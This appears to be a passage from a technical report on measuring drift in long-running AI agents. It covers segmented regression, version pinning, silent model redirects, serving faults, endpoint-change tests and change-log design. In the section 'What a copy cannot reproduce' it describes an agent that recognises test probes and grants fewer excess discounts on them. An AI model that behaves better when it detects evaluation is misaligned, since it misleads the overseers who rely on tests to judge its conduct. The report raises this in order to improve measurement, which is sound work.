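An agent's history can also mask the effect of a new prompt. *Inherited Goal Drift* changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Comparing those two models before and after the edit would suggest that it had no effect, although the same prompt might have worked with an empty history.

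A study that reverses a configuration change also needs a control to show whether adding any memory, whatever its content, affects the replies. Tallam followed his small experiment with a pilot on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. He again replaced a cautious self-description, added memory and then restored the description. After the restoration, the replies were still on average about 80% as far from the originals as they had been before it, by a measure of similarity in meaning. But the memory consisted of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, and any added text might have had that effect.

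Tallam acknowledges this and plans a condition that restores the description and clears the memory. An agent in that condition would receive the same input as the original agent, so its replies would differ from the original's only through random variation. A memory of the same length gathered under the cautious description would be a better comparison.

### Segmented regression for finished runs

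When a run is over and nobody saved its states, an analyst has only the daily rates and the dates of the changes. Segmented regression fits a line to each segment instead of a single line to the whole run. With changes on days c₁, c₂ and so on, the model for the rate on day t is

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + Σₖ [γₖ · 1(t ≥ cₖ) + δₖ · max(0, t − cₖ)] + eₜ

Here β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the slope before any change. For each change k, γₖ is the jump in level on the day of the change and δₖ is the change in slope. The indicator 1(t ≥ cₖ) is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and eₜ is the remaining error. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) uses this model with a single break, in November 2022, to study the wording of scientific abstracts.

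In the earlier example, discounts drifted up by 0.2 points a day and a stricter model cut them by 12 points. The regression would give a slope of 0.2, a jump of −12 and no change in slope. Even the correct slope doesn't prove drift, because a gradual change in the customers would produce the same slope.

Several common situations defeat the method:

- **Changes on the same day.** If the owner swaps the model and edits the prompt on day 30, the two changes have identical terms in the equation. The regression can estimate only their combined effect.
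- **Short segments.** At 40 requests a day and a rate near 10%, chance alone moves the daily rate by about 4.7 points. The standard error of a slope is then 0.10 points a day over 30 days but 0.52 over 10 days. A drift of 0.2 points a day is barely detectable in the longer segment and invisible in the shorter one.
- **Changes triggered by behaviour.** If the owner edits the prompt after an unusually bad week, the estimated jump includes regression to the mean.

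Drift may not follow a straight line. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) studies how simulated characters lose their assigned personality during a conversation, and found that a line with a bend fitted drift in the untreated conversations much better than a straight line did. If an agent's drift levels off around day 30, a model swap on that day will appear to have stopped it. The researchers chose the shape of the curve from the untreated conversations before they compared treatments, which a team with a single agent can't do.

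Repeating a test on false dates, when the change being studied did not occur, is a useful check on the result. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) examines whether language models made em-dashes more common in congressional press releases. Its plan specified three placebo dates from before such models were in wide use. An apparent jump on those dates would have suggested that em-dashes were becoming more popular for other reasons. The shop's analyst could run the same check on days 10 and 20. Similar jumps on those days would be a reason to distrust the one on day 30.

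### A deployed agent with a change log

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a commercial agent that conducts job interviews by video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 interviews from March to August 2026. The researchers reconstructed the agent's changes from its code repository and found three that affected its behaviour. They also used the provider's launch dates for other models as placebos, because those launches didn't change the deployed agent.

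The raw scores rose at first, then flattened after a stricter reviewer joined in May. The two main reviewers' scores for the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Once the scores were corrected for this difference, the agent's reliability showed a rise of 0.53 standard deviations over the period. A firm that trusted the raw scores could have concluded that progress had stalled.

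Reliability also changed considerably between the recorded updates. Zhang and Esposito call this drift, but their term includes unrecorded settings, changes by the model provider and a different mix of candidates. They do not show that the agent's history caused the change in reliability, and they make no causal claim about the evaluation programme.

A segmented regression would not have separated drift from the effects of the updates. With three updates, it would have needed eight coefficients, and there were only 14 batches of scores. The last two updates were 13 days apart and batches came about every two weeks, so roughly one batch could fall between them. The April update also combined a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a large prompt revision.

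### Thirty days that count as seven or eight

Daily rates usually resemble those of the day before. A generous note can influence an agent for weeks, and a customer's post about a discount can bring similar requests for days. If neighbouring days have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, the average of n days is about as precise as the average of

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

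independent days. With 30 days and ρ = 0.6, this gives 30 × 0.4/1.6 = 7.5. The standard error is twice as large as an ordinary calculation suggests, so a difference that looks like three standard errors is really 1.5. To get as much information as 30 independent days would provide, the owner would need 120 days.

A short run also gives only an imprecise estimate of the correlation. An estimate of 0.6 from 30 days has a margin of error of almost 0.3, so the effective number of days could be from about 2 to 16. Collecting more requests per day doesn't solve this, because it reduces the chance error within each day but not the slow movement from one day to the next.

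### Neighbouring weather stations

For decades, climate researchers have had to separate gradual change from changes in equipment. A weather station may move to a cooler site or get a new thermometer, often without a record of the date, and the resulting step in its readings can look like a change in climate. *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) describes an automated method for finding such steps by comparing each station with its neighbours.

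The method subtracts one station's monthly temperatures from another's. If X and Y are neighbouring stations, the difference is

Xₜ − Yₜ = (μX − μY) + (βX − βY)t + (sX,ₜ − sY,ₜ) + (εX,ₜ − εY,ₜ)

where μ is a station's average level, β its trend, s the total shift from moves and new instruments, and ε the remaining variation. A heatwave that reaches both stations largely cancels out, while a step at one of them remains. To find out which station moved, the program compares many pairs. If station X shows a break with all its neighbours in the same month and the neighbours show none with each other, X is responsible.

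For Chula Vista in California, for example, the program compared the station's daytime temperatures with those of neighbouring stations and found two breaks, which matched station moves in January 1982 and April 1985. In simulated records with known steps, the method found about 67% of the steps, and most of those it missed were small. About 7% of its detections were false when the records contained only steps, but almost 20% were when the records also contained local trends. It could hardly distinguish a trend lasting less than two years from a step.

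Recorded dates of changes help because searching every month for a change requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. Even with recorded dates, Menne and Williams estimate only a combined effect when two changes occur at the same weather station within 24 months. Analysts face the same problem over shorter intervals when an agent's operator changes something every week.

The shop's analyst could use other shops' agents as neighbours if they serve similar customers and did not change on day 30. Their rates must also move closely with the rate of the shop's own agent, because subtracting one of two equally variable series from the other reduces noise only if their correlation is above 0.5. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) shows the value of a good comparison. The trend in petition outcomes seemed to steepen after the platform began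 testing an AI writing tool, but it also steepened in the control countries.

The method fails when all the neighbours change together. If every station gets the same new thermometer in the same month, X and Y shift by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. If a provider updates the model behind every shop's agent overnight, comparing the shops won't reveal the update. The four Andon Labs stations have a related problem, because they all changed models within about five days in spring. Every pair could show a break at that time, and there would be no unchanged station to help identify the cause.

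Taking differences between neighbours also cancels any trend they share. Climate researchers want this, because they use the differences to correct individual stations and then study the trend that remains in all of them. It can be a serious drawback for studying drift. If, as their memories grow, all the shops' agents become more generous at the same rate, the differences between them will stay flat. At least one neighbour should therefore have a much younger memory.

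### What a copy cannot reproduce

An agent may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose model A grants excess discounts in 5% of requests and model B in 15%, but model B recognises half of the probes and grants excess discounts in only 5% of those. The owner will measure 10% for model B and underestimate the effect of the swap by half. The bias would be the same for both models if they recognised tests equally often and reacted alike, but a newer model may be better at spotting a test. A fresh memory could also reveal the test, since a shop with no past customers looks artificial.

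Probes taken from real conversations should be harder to recognise as tests. This is one reason for OpenAI's approach, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the approach helps with this. The paper also treats agents that use many tools as a harder case. A copy of the shop's agent can't issue real refunds during a replay, so someone has to simulate the payment system's responses. A mistake in the simulation could reveal the test or change what the agent does next.

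Customers are even harder to simulate. A replay can show how A would have answered a customer's first message on day 45, but not whether the customer would have accepted a refusal, argued or gone to another shop. A language model can play the customer, but it may haggle more politely or give up sooner than the person did. After a few turns, the result depends on the simulated customer as well as the agent.

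## Version pinning, and changes made under an unchanged name

The parallel copies described above depend on version pinning, which means keeping every controllable part of the configuration at a stated version throughout a study. Writing a model name into a settings file is only a small part of this, and in several documented cases the same name referred to a different model within weeks.

### What has to stay fixed

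| Part | How the operator fixes it | Who can still change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Request a fixed snapshot and check the model name in every response | The provider, by redirecting the name or by running the model differently |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | State every value, including those that match the default | The provider, by withdrawing a setting or redefining a level such as "high" |
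| System prompt | Save the full text and compare its checksum before each call | The provider, by adding text; the scaffold's developer, through an update |
| Tools | Save every description; run private copies of the services where possible | Whoever runs the tool server or the website behind it |
| Scaffold | Install one build with all its libraries and switch off updates | The developer, if it hosts the scaffold |
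| Memory and retrieval rules | Fix the rules for storing, summarising, searching and deleting, and the models that carry them out | The providers of those models |
| Judge model | Pin it like the agent's model and regularly re-score a fixed set of human-scored items | The judge's provider |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and almost any edit to the file changes the code. The operator should apply checksums only to text that people wrote. Text the agent writes for itself is part of the run's history, and freezing it would remove what is being studied. If an agent can edit its own instruction file, the simplest arrangement is to split the file in two and lock only the owner's part.

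Operators can no longer hold some settings constant. Google deprecated temperature and two other sampling settings on 21 July 2026, according to its release notes for the Gemini API. An operator who had kept the temperature at 0 for months might be unable to do so on the next model.

Hosted agents are harder to pin because the provider controls the scaffold as well. In September 2026 Google released a new version of Antigravity, an agent that runs on its servers. The old version edited a file by rewriting all of it, while the new one replaces a range of lines. Google scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days after the release. An analyst who measured how much text the agent wrote per edit would have seen a sudden drop. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's notices, Google gave the hosted agent a new default model on 12 November.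 Anyone who specified the agent but not the model could have received a new model without changing anything.

Retrieval rules are easy to forget. Many memory systems search old notes with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar ones. Providers retire these models too, and if the replacement represents texts differently, the operator has to run the whole archive through it. The agent may then find different notes for the same request, even though the notes haven't changed.

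### Names that lead to more than one model

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, an auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable version, so `gemini-2.0-flash` stood for the snapshot `gemini-2.0-flash-001`. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the alias and the stable version had the same name, so a log entry with that name doesn't show whether the operator meant the alias or the stable version.

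The model behind some aliases changes often. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. An agent that used this alias from the start of January to June would have run on at least three models.

OpenAI puts dates in the names of many snapshots. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a notice that the company will shut down four dated GPT-5 snapshots on 10 December 2026. The customer uses one of them, `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`, and asks whether the undated name `gpt-5-mini` will keep working. If it does, requests to it will presumably go to a newer snapshot, and a study that used the undated name would continue without an error message.

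Even a model name that includes a date can be redirected to a different model. In May 2025, developers reported that Google had done this with a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's release notes for 6 May confirm it. The notes announce `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` and state that the name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` will automatically point to it. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer posted a response to a request for the March model that listed the May model in its model version field.

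Google publicly recorded the redirect on the day of the release, although it is described as silent in the thread. The fairer complaint is that developers had no warning. One participant replied that Google had labelled the model a preview, and that previews can change without notice. That is a reasonable defence of Google's terms, but it doesn't help a researcher whose run continued across 6 May. According to the thread, the maintainers of the programming benchmark Aider had found a mistake in their cost figures for the March model and could no longer rerun the test to correct it. Another participant would have preferred Google to switch the model off, because an error message is easier to diagnose than an application that starts to behave differently.

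The same name could also refer to different models on two of Google's services. A developer in the thread compared outputs from the March and May names on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service, using a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0. The texts, probabilities and token counts differed, which suggested that Vertex AI still served the March model. This is one user's test without published data, but it is a good reason to record the service as well as the model name.

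On 26 June 2025 Google redirected both dated previews again, to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The name with the March date had therefore pointed to three models in the 12 weeks since its release on 4 April.

These dates matter for the AI Village's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, one of the better candidates for drift there. The agent joined on 24 April 2025, almost two months before Google released a stable model with that name, so it must have started on an early version. If the Village used the Gemini API, the model changed by 26 June at the latest, when Google also shut down the experimental version. The agent's plea for help in July would then have come from a newer model reading memories written by an older one. A test for drift in this agent should start after the last of these changes.

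It has also become harder to check whether a new copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would develop the same beliefs. According to Releasebot, the Gemini API has sent requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, so a researcher who started new copies under that name would be testing a different model.

Operators can catch most redirects by comparing the model name in each response with the one they requested, and can stop the run if the two differ. This works only if the provider reports the name correctly, and it can't detect a change in how the provider runs the same model.

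### Faults in running the same model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers running Claude that made its answers worse in August and September 2025, although the model itself had not changed. The Claude Code problems of 2026 came instead from the software around the model.

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
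- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Answers to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **A compiler bug.** In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed an old workaround. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

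An agent's work could have become worse during this period even if its operator had changed nothing. Misrouting was limited for more than three weeks, then peaked about two days after the change of 29 August. Even a complete record of the operator's own changes would not have explained such a decline, and the operator might have blamed the agent's accumulated history.

The misrouting was also "sticky": once a conversation reached the wrong kind of server, its later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one misrouted message. If the shop owner had run two identical copies and only one had been misrouted, the owner would have seen a lasting difference between them and might have attributed it to their memories. Running several copies per condition, and starting new sessions at intervals, would make this mistake less likely.

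The service mattered as well. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. It announced on its status page on 12 September that it had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). An analyst who publishes a claim of drift soon after a run ends may therefore do so before the provider has found its error.

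### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at this task. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions but improved on questions that require several steps of research. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

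Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers took it to prove. A model that calls every number composite, without doing any mathematics, scores 0% on a list of primes, 100% on composites and 50% on an equal mixture. If an update changes only the answer a model gives when it is guessing, its score on a list of primes can fall sharply while its mathematical skill is unchanged. Similarly, a program that tests generated code may reject a correct solution because the model has wrapped it in extra formatting.

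Even if the criticism is right, an operator whose prompts suited the March version still had to rewrite them. Benchmark questions of this kind also carry no accumulated history, so the study shows that an update alone can cause changes that large. An agent that had been running since March could have shown all of them without drifting.

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores monthly. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The researchers found notable changes from March to April and from June to July, with stable results in between, and inferred that OpenAI had updated the model around those times. This is plausible, but monthly measurements can't distinguish an overnight update from a change spread over three weeks.

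### Why identical requests get different answers

An unchanged model can answer a repeated request differently even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token, so a different answer does not by itself show that the model has changed.

One reason is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) − 1,000 gives 0, while (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.4 gives 0.4. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers may have little in common after that point. For an agent, one different word can lead to a different tool call and then to a different history.

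Anthropic's compiler bug was an extreme case. Its effects depended on batch size and on which operations ran before and after, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

An operator therefore needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Suppose the shop owner sends 100 prompts twice on day 1, at temperature 0, and 10 of the pairs differ. On day 30 the owner sends them again, and 13 answers differ from the first set. The standard error of the difference between 10% and 13% is about 4.5 percentage points, so this is no evidence of a change. If 30 answers differ instead, the gap is more than three and a half standard errors. The owner should collect the first two sets at different hours, since server load also varies during an ordinary day.

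### Testing whether an endpoint has changed

An endpoint is the address to which software sends its requests. Comparing exact texts, as in the example above, wastes a lot of information, because almost every long answer is unique at higher temperatures. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao and colleagues instead treat the problem as a comparison of two distributions. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, describes their method, which needs nothing from the provider except answers. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted source and from the endpoint, and compares them by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

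MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two trusted answers, y and y′ are two answers from the endpoint, E is the average over many pairs, and k is a score for how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues base the score on the number of positions at which the texts differ. Suppose two trusted answers match at 60% of positions on average, two answers from the endpoint also match at 60%, and a trusted answer matches one from the endpoint at 50%. The result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both sources served the same model, the result would be close to zero. The tester can shuffle the source labels many times and repeat the calculation to find out how large a value chance can produce.

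A drift study can use answers that the operator collected on the first day as the trusted answers. The test then works for closed models too, and it checks whether the endpoint still behaves as it did at the start, which is the right question for a drift study.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu and colleagues compare an API endpoint with a local copy of the model, so their method suits models whose weights are public. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, uses the copy to score how typical each answer is, and ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 200 prompts, about 20 answers should fall in the least typical tenth. Suppose the provider secretly sends a fifth of requests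 to a cheaper model, and half of that model's answers fall in that tenth. The expected number rises to 36, almost four standard errors above 20. The test would require 200 paid requests and 20,000 local ones.

A test for model substitution can be too tolerant for a study of drift. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to catch providers who secretly use a cheaper model for some requests. Honest providers also differ in undocumented ways, such as temperature scaling and default system prompts, but these choices tend to shift all the answers together. The method looks instead for the few answers that seem wrong for the claimed model, which are a sign of partial substitution. This reduces false accusations of fraud. But a new default system prompt can imitate drift, and an operator who relied on this test alone might miss the change. The test by Zhu and colleagues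 is meant to detect any observable deviation, including hidden prompts and fine-tuning.

Operators of long runs also need tests cheap enough to repeat every day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model assigned. The researchers checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (15% of the total) but could not confirm that the changes were real. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

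Hourly testing can produce many false alarms. Four months contain about 2,900 hours, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 29 on an endpoint that never changed. The researchers therefore flagged a shift only if it was large both in absolute terms and relative to that endpoint's usual variation.

Many providers don't return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the answers. It looks for border inputs, prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between two tokens, and sends them at a low temperature. For two tokens whose scores differ by d, the probability of the first at temperature T is

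p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If the scores are tied, p is 50%. Suppose an update moves d from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, p rises to only 50.5%, and by the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the change takes about 157,000 answers on each side of the update. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 88%, and about 22 answers on each side are enough. The researchers demonstrated their method on 131 endpoints and report that it costs about one-thirtieth as much as alternatives. Border inputs may also amplify harmless rounding differences, so tests that use them need a baseline of ordinary variation too.

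None of these tests is well suited to faults that affect few requests. When misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, a test with 200 independent prompts had a 20% chance of getting no faulty answers, and one or two faulty answers would hardly have changed the average. Short test prompts can also miss a change that appears only in long conversations or when the model uses tools, so the operator should include some prompts as long as the agent's own.

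### Models that retire before the study ends

Providers may withdraw a model before a long run is over. The table shows what happened to five Gemini models, according to Google's release notes and Releasebot's copy of the later notes.

| Model | Released | Requests go to another model from | Days | Notice in the release notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 111 | 11 days |
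| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 142 | Same day |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 63 | 14 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 | 29 days |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted long enough for a six-month study. All of these models except Gemini 3 Pro Preview were generally available, so avoiding previews would not have solved the problem. These are all models whose requests Google redirected, and others may last longer. In June 2026, for example, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a shutdown date a year after its release.

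Published retirement dates are only a rough guide. The same list gave 16 October 2026 as the earliest date for retiring Gemini 2.5 Pro and recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as its replacement. On 18 September Google wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice, but 45 days later it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and chose Gemini 3.8 Flash as the replacement. The switch also changed how the interface handles reasoning settings and removed the sampling settings, so a redirected run would differ in more than its model.

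Google's wording can also mislead. The June list defines a shutdown as when the endpoint is no longer available. But when Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March, the name kept working and pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

OpenAI states that a model it has shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard interface. A run that depends on that model then fails visibly, which is inconvenient but safer for the data. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that on 2 June 2026 the company gave six months' notice that it would shut down several image models. According to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a third-party guide, the minimum notice is three months for specialised variants and can be as little as two weeks for previews, and OpenAI may give less for safety or legal reasons.

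Researchers can reduce the risk by starting soon after a model's release and saving the agent's state often, so that they can run the comparison of models and memories before the old model disappears. They should not wait until the final weeks, because Google Cloud blocks new access a month before retirement. In September 2026, Google also limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, so a second team trying to repeat a study could have been shut out while the first team's agent was still running.

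### Running the model oneself

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is a more reliable solution. The operator stores the weights, checks them against a checksum and runs them on their own machines. No provider can then point the name at a different model or retire the model, and another team can repeat the run years later. The operator still has to pin the software that runs the model, because an update could introduce the kinds of fault that Anthropic found. Rounding differences also remain unless the operator controls the size and order of the batches.

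Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company doesn't give the same protection. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* concludes that undisclosed changes are common whether or not the model is open.

The drawback is that the results apply only to the model the researchers ran. A year-long run of a pinned open-weight model could show that accumulated history can change an agent's behaviour, but not how much it had changed Claude Haiku 4.5 at the radio station. Running a large model for months also requires expensive hardware. A sensible compromise is to study the general effect on an open-weight model and make shorter, carefully monitored comparisons on the closed models people use.

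### The world outside the configuration

Operators cannot pin the internet or the customers. They could give the agent saved copies of web pages, but an agent running a shop with last spring's prices will soon make bad decisions for a reason unrelated to its memory. Customers also learn how to deal with an agent, and new customers may replace them.

Pinning makes one of these problems worse. A pinned model's knowledge ends at a fixed date, so it becomes more outdated as the run continues. By the tenth month, the shop's agent may recommend discontinued products or misunderstand a new tax rule. Such errors would increase steadily while the configuration stayed the same, so they would look like drift. A second copy of the agent, with the same model but a fresh memory, should make the same errors, so the operator can subtract them from the change measured in the original agent.

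### Repairs during a pinned run

Operators may object that pinning forces them to leave known faults in place. If the shop's agent reveals customers' addresses, the owner can't wait four months for a study to end. A run without repairs would also differ from ordinary use, in which operators fix things all the time.

The owner can repair the live agent at once, record the change and keep a pinned copy of the unrepaired version running alongside it. The repair splits the live agent's data into two segments, but the copy provides an unbroken record. If the fault is dangerous, the owner should block the copy's outgoing messages, although this makes its history less realistic.

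Most changes are less urgent than a leak, and the owner can save them for dates fixed in advance. Suppose the owner of the 60-day run wants to change something every five days. With the figures from the earlier example, the slope of the daily discount rate within a five-day segment has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points a day from chance alone. If the owner instead makes the changes in batches on days 20 and 40, each segment lasts 20 days and the standard error falls to about 0.18. The owner can no longer separate the effects of changes made on the same day, but this matters little if the purpose is to measure drift between the batches.

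The objection that pinned runs are unrealistic is partly right. Replacing a model may interrupt a habit that the old model would have reinforced for months, so a pinned agent could drift further than one that receives regular updates. A pinned run shows how an agent's accumulated history affects its behavior under one configuration. Predicting how an ordinary shop's agent will behave after a year also requires data from agents whose owners kept updating them.

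## What a change log would have to record

A log entry that reads "31 March: new model" would date the shop agent's model swap but would not rule out most explanations of the extra discounts. Readers could not tell whether the owner switched because discounts had already risen, whether the instructions changed too, or whether anyone kept the old memory. Each field in a change log should help a later reader test at least one explanation.

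### An entry for the day-30 swap

Suppose the shop's run began on 2 March. The owner writes the entry below just before the swap, and adds a few details afterwards.

| Field | Entry | Rival explanation a reader can test |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 6. Entry 1 lists the starting configuration; entries 2 to 5 are weekly notes of "no change" | A missing entry hides the real cause |
| Time | Day 30, 31 March 2026, 09:40 UTC. Added later: first reply from model B at 09:42 | Discounts rose before the swap |
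| Part changed | Model only; the scaffold sends the same settings as before | A new default setting caused the rise |
| Old and new version | `model-a-2025-11-12` to `model-b-2026-02-20`; responses carry the same names | The provider had already redirected the old name |
| Prompt, tools and scaffold | Same checksums as on day 1; full texts in the code repository | The owner also edited an instruction |
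| Memory | B takes over all of A's notes; the owner saved a copy at 09:38 | The rise depends on A's notes |
| Reach | The shop's only agent; all email and chat at once | A slow rise reflects a gradual rollout |
| Who decided, who carried it out | The owner, in both cases | The provider or the agent made the change |
| Reason | On 10 March the provider announced that it would retire model A on 31 May | The owner had another motive |
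| Did behaviour prompt it? | No; 28 excess discounts in 560 requests over the previous 14 days | Drift or one bad week led to the swap |
| Expected effect | Faster replies, same discounts; watch until day 50, when A's last notes expire | Someone invented the explanation afterwards |
| Other events | None known since day 20. Added on day 40: none since the swap | Customers or another change caused the rise |
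| Measurement | The same script has counted discounts since day 1 | The count changed, not the agent |
| Rollback | Possible until 31 May. Added on day 60: not used | The timing was a coincidence, which switching back would test |

An inaccurate date in the log can make a sudden change look like drift. If the log dated the swap a week late, the first segment would last 37 days and include seven days of model B. A line fitted to that segment with the formula given earlier would show discounts climbing by about 0.25 percentage points a day, although the rate was flat until the real swap.

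The most important field records whether the agent's behaviour prompted the change, because that determines how far a reader can trust the jump that follows. A yes or no may not be enough. The owner had to replace model A by 31 May anyway, but might have chosen 31 March because of a bad week. The retirement would then explain the swap but not its date, and regression to the mean could still distort the comparison. The owner should therefore also record the latest figures and whether the change would have happened on that day without them.

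Recording the expected effect of each change helps rule out coincidental matches between changes and shifts in behavior, which become more likely as the log grows. If the owner adds an instruction to keep replies short and predicts shorter replies, a drop in length the next day is fairly good evidence that the instruction worked. A drop in refunds that nobody predicted is much weaker evidence that the instruction caused it.

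A checksum shows that two prompts differ but not how, so the log also needs the full text. Many scaffolds insert the current date into the prompt, which would change the checksum every day. The owner should compute the checksum before the scaffold fills in such details.

### Events outside the configuration

Some events need an entry even when nobody has changed the configuration. When a person writes to the agent outside its ordinary work, the log should include the message, the sender's role and whether the sender was responding to something the agent did. Andon Labs has not published these details for the encouragement it sent DJ Claude.

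The log must include the text before and after each memory edit. For a reset, it should point to a saved copy of what the operator deleted, because without that copy nobody can later compare the agent with and without that memory.

Outages matter because an agent's notes can expire while it is idle. In the earlier example with 20-day notes, discounts jumped around day 40, when model B's notes began to outnumber model A's. If the agent had been offline for the first five days after the swap, A's notes would have kept expiring while B wrote none, and the jump would have come around day 43. An analyst who didn't know about the outage might count the late jump as evidence against the correct explanation, that the change in the mix of notes caused it.

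When the audience changes, the entry should include the date, the approximate number of new people and how they can reach the agent. They may influence it without writing to it. According to Shimabukuro, the radio hosts could inspect their own analytics, so data showing a surge of listeners after the public launch could have entered their histories directly.

The same log should also record changes to a judge model, to the rule for choosing transcripts or to the script that counts discounts. If these changes are in a separate file, a reader may never compare the dates. A weekly "no change" entry also helps, because a month without entries could otherwise mean either that nothing changed or that nobody was keeping the log.

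### What software can record by itself

Software can record much of this automatically. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the data that programs record about their own operation. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for work with language models, including one for the model requested (such as `gpt-4`) and another for the model that answered (such as `gpt-4-0613`). If a scaffold records both on every call and the provider reports the name correctly, the log would show a redirect on the day it happens.

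Other fields hold the agent's version, the system instructions, the sampling settings and any documents that a search returned. If the agent searches its memory, these documents show which old notes were in the model's context. That is valuable evidence for a claim of drift.

A default installation may record less. OpenTelemetry advises against storing the optional parts of tool definitions by default, because they can be large, so a rewritten tool description might not appear in the log. An older version of its rules, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires software that captures prompts and replies to let users switch this off, partly for privacy. The list in *Gen AI* has no field for the requested reasoning effort, the state of the agent's memory or the reason for a change. It does include the number of reasoning tokens, so a log with that count could have shown the effect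 of Anthropic's lower default effort in Claude Code, though not the setting itself.

The field names are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* gives them the status "Development" and says existing software should keep using the older version by default. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. One field, `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`, has become `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. A chart based on the old name could drop to zero when someone updates the logging software, so the update needs its own entry in the change log.

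Prompts, tool lists and scaffold code belong in a version control system such as Git, which stores each commit with its author, date and identifier. If the scaffold writes that identifier into the agent-version field on every call, a reader can find the exact prompt behind any reply. A version number typed by hand works only if someone remembers to change it. An agent that edits its own files should save them under a separate account, and the log should link each edit to the conversation that led to it, because the owner may have dictated the new text.

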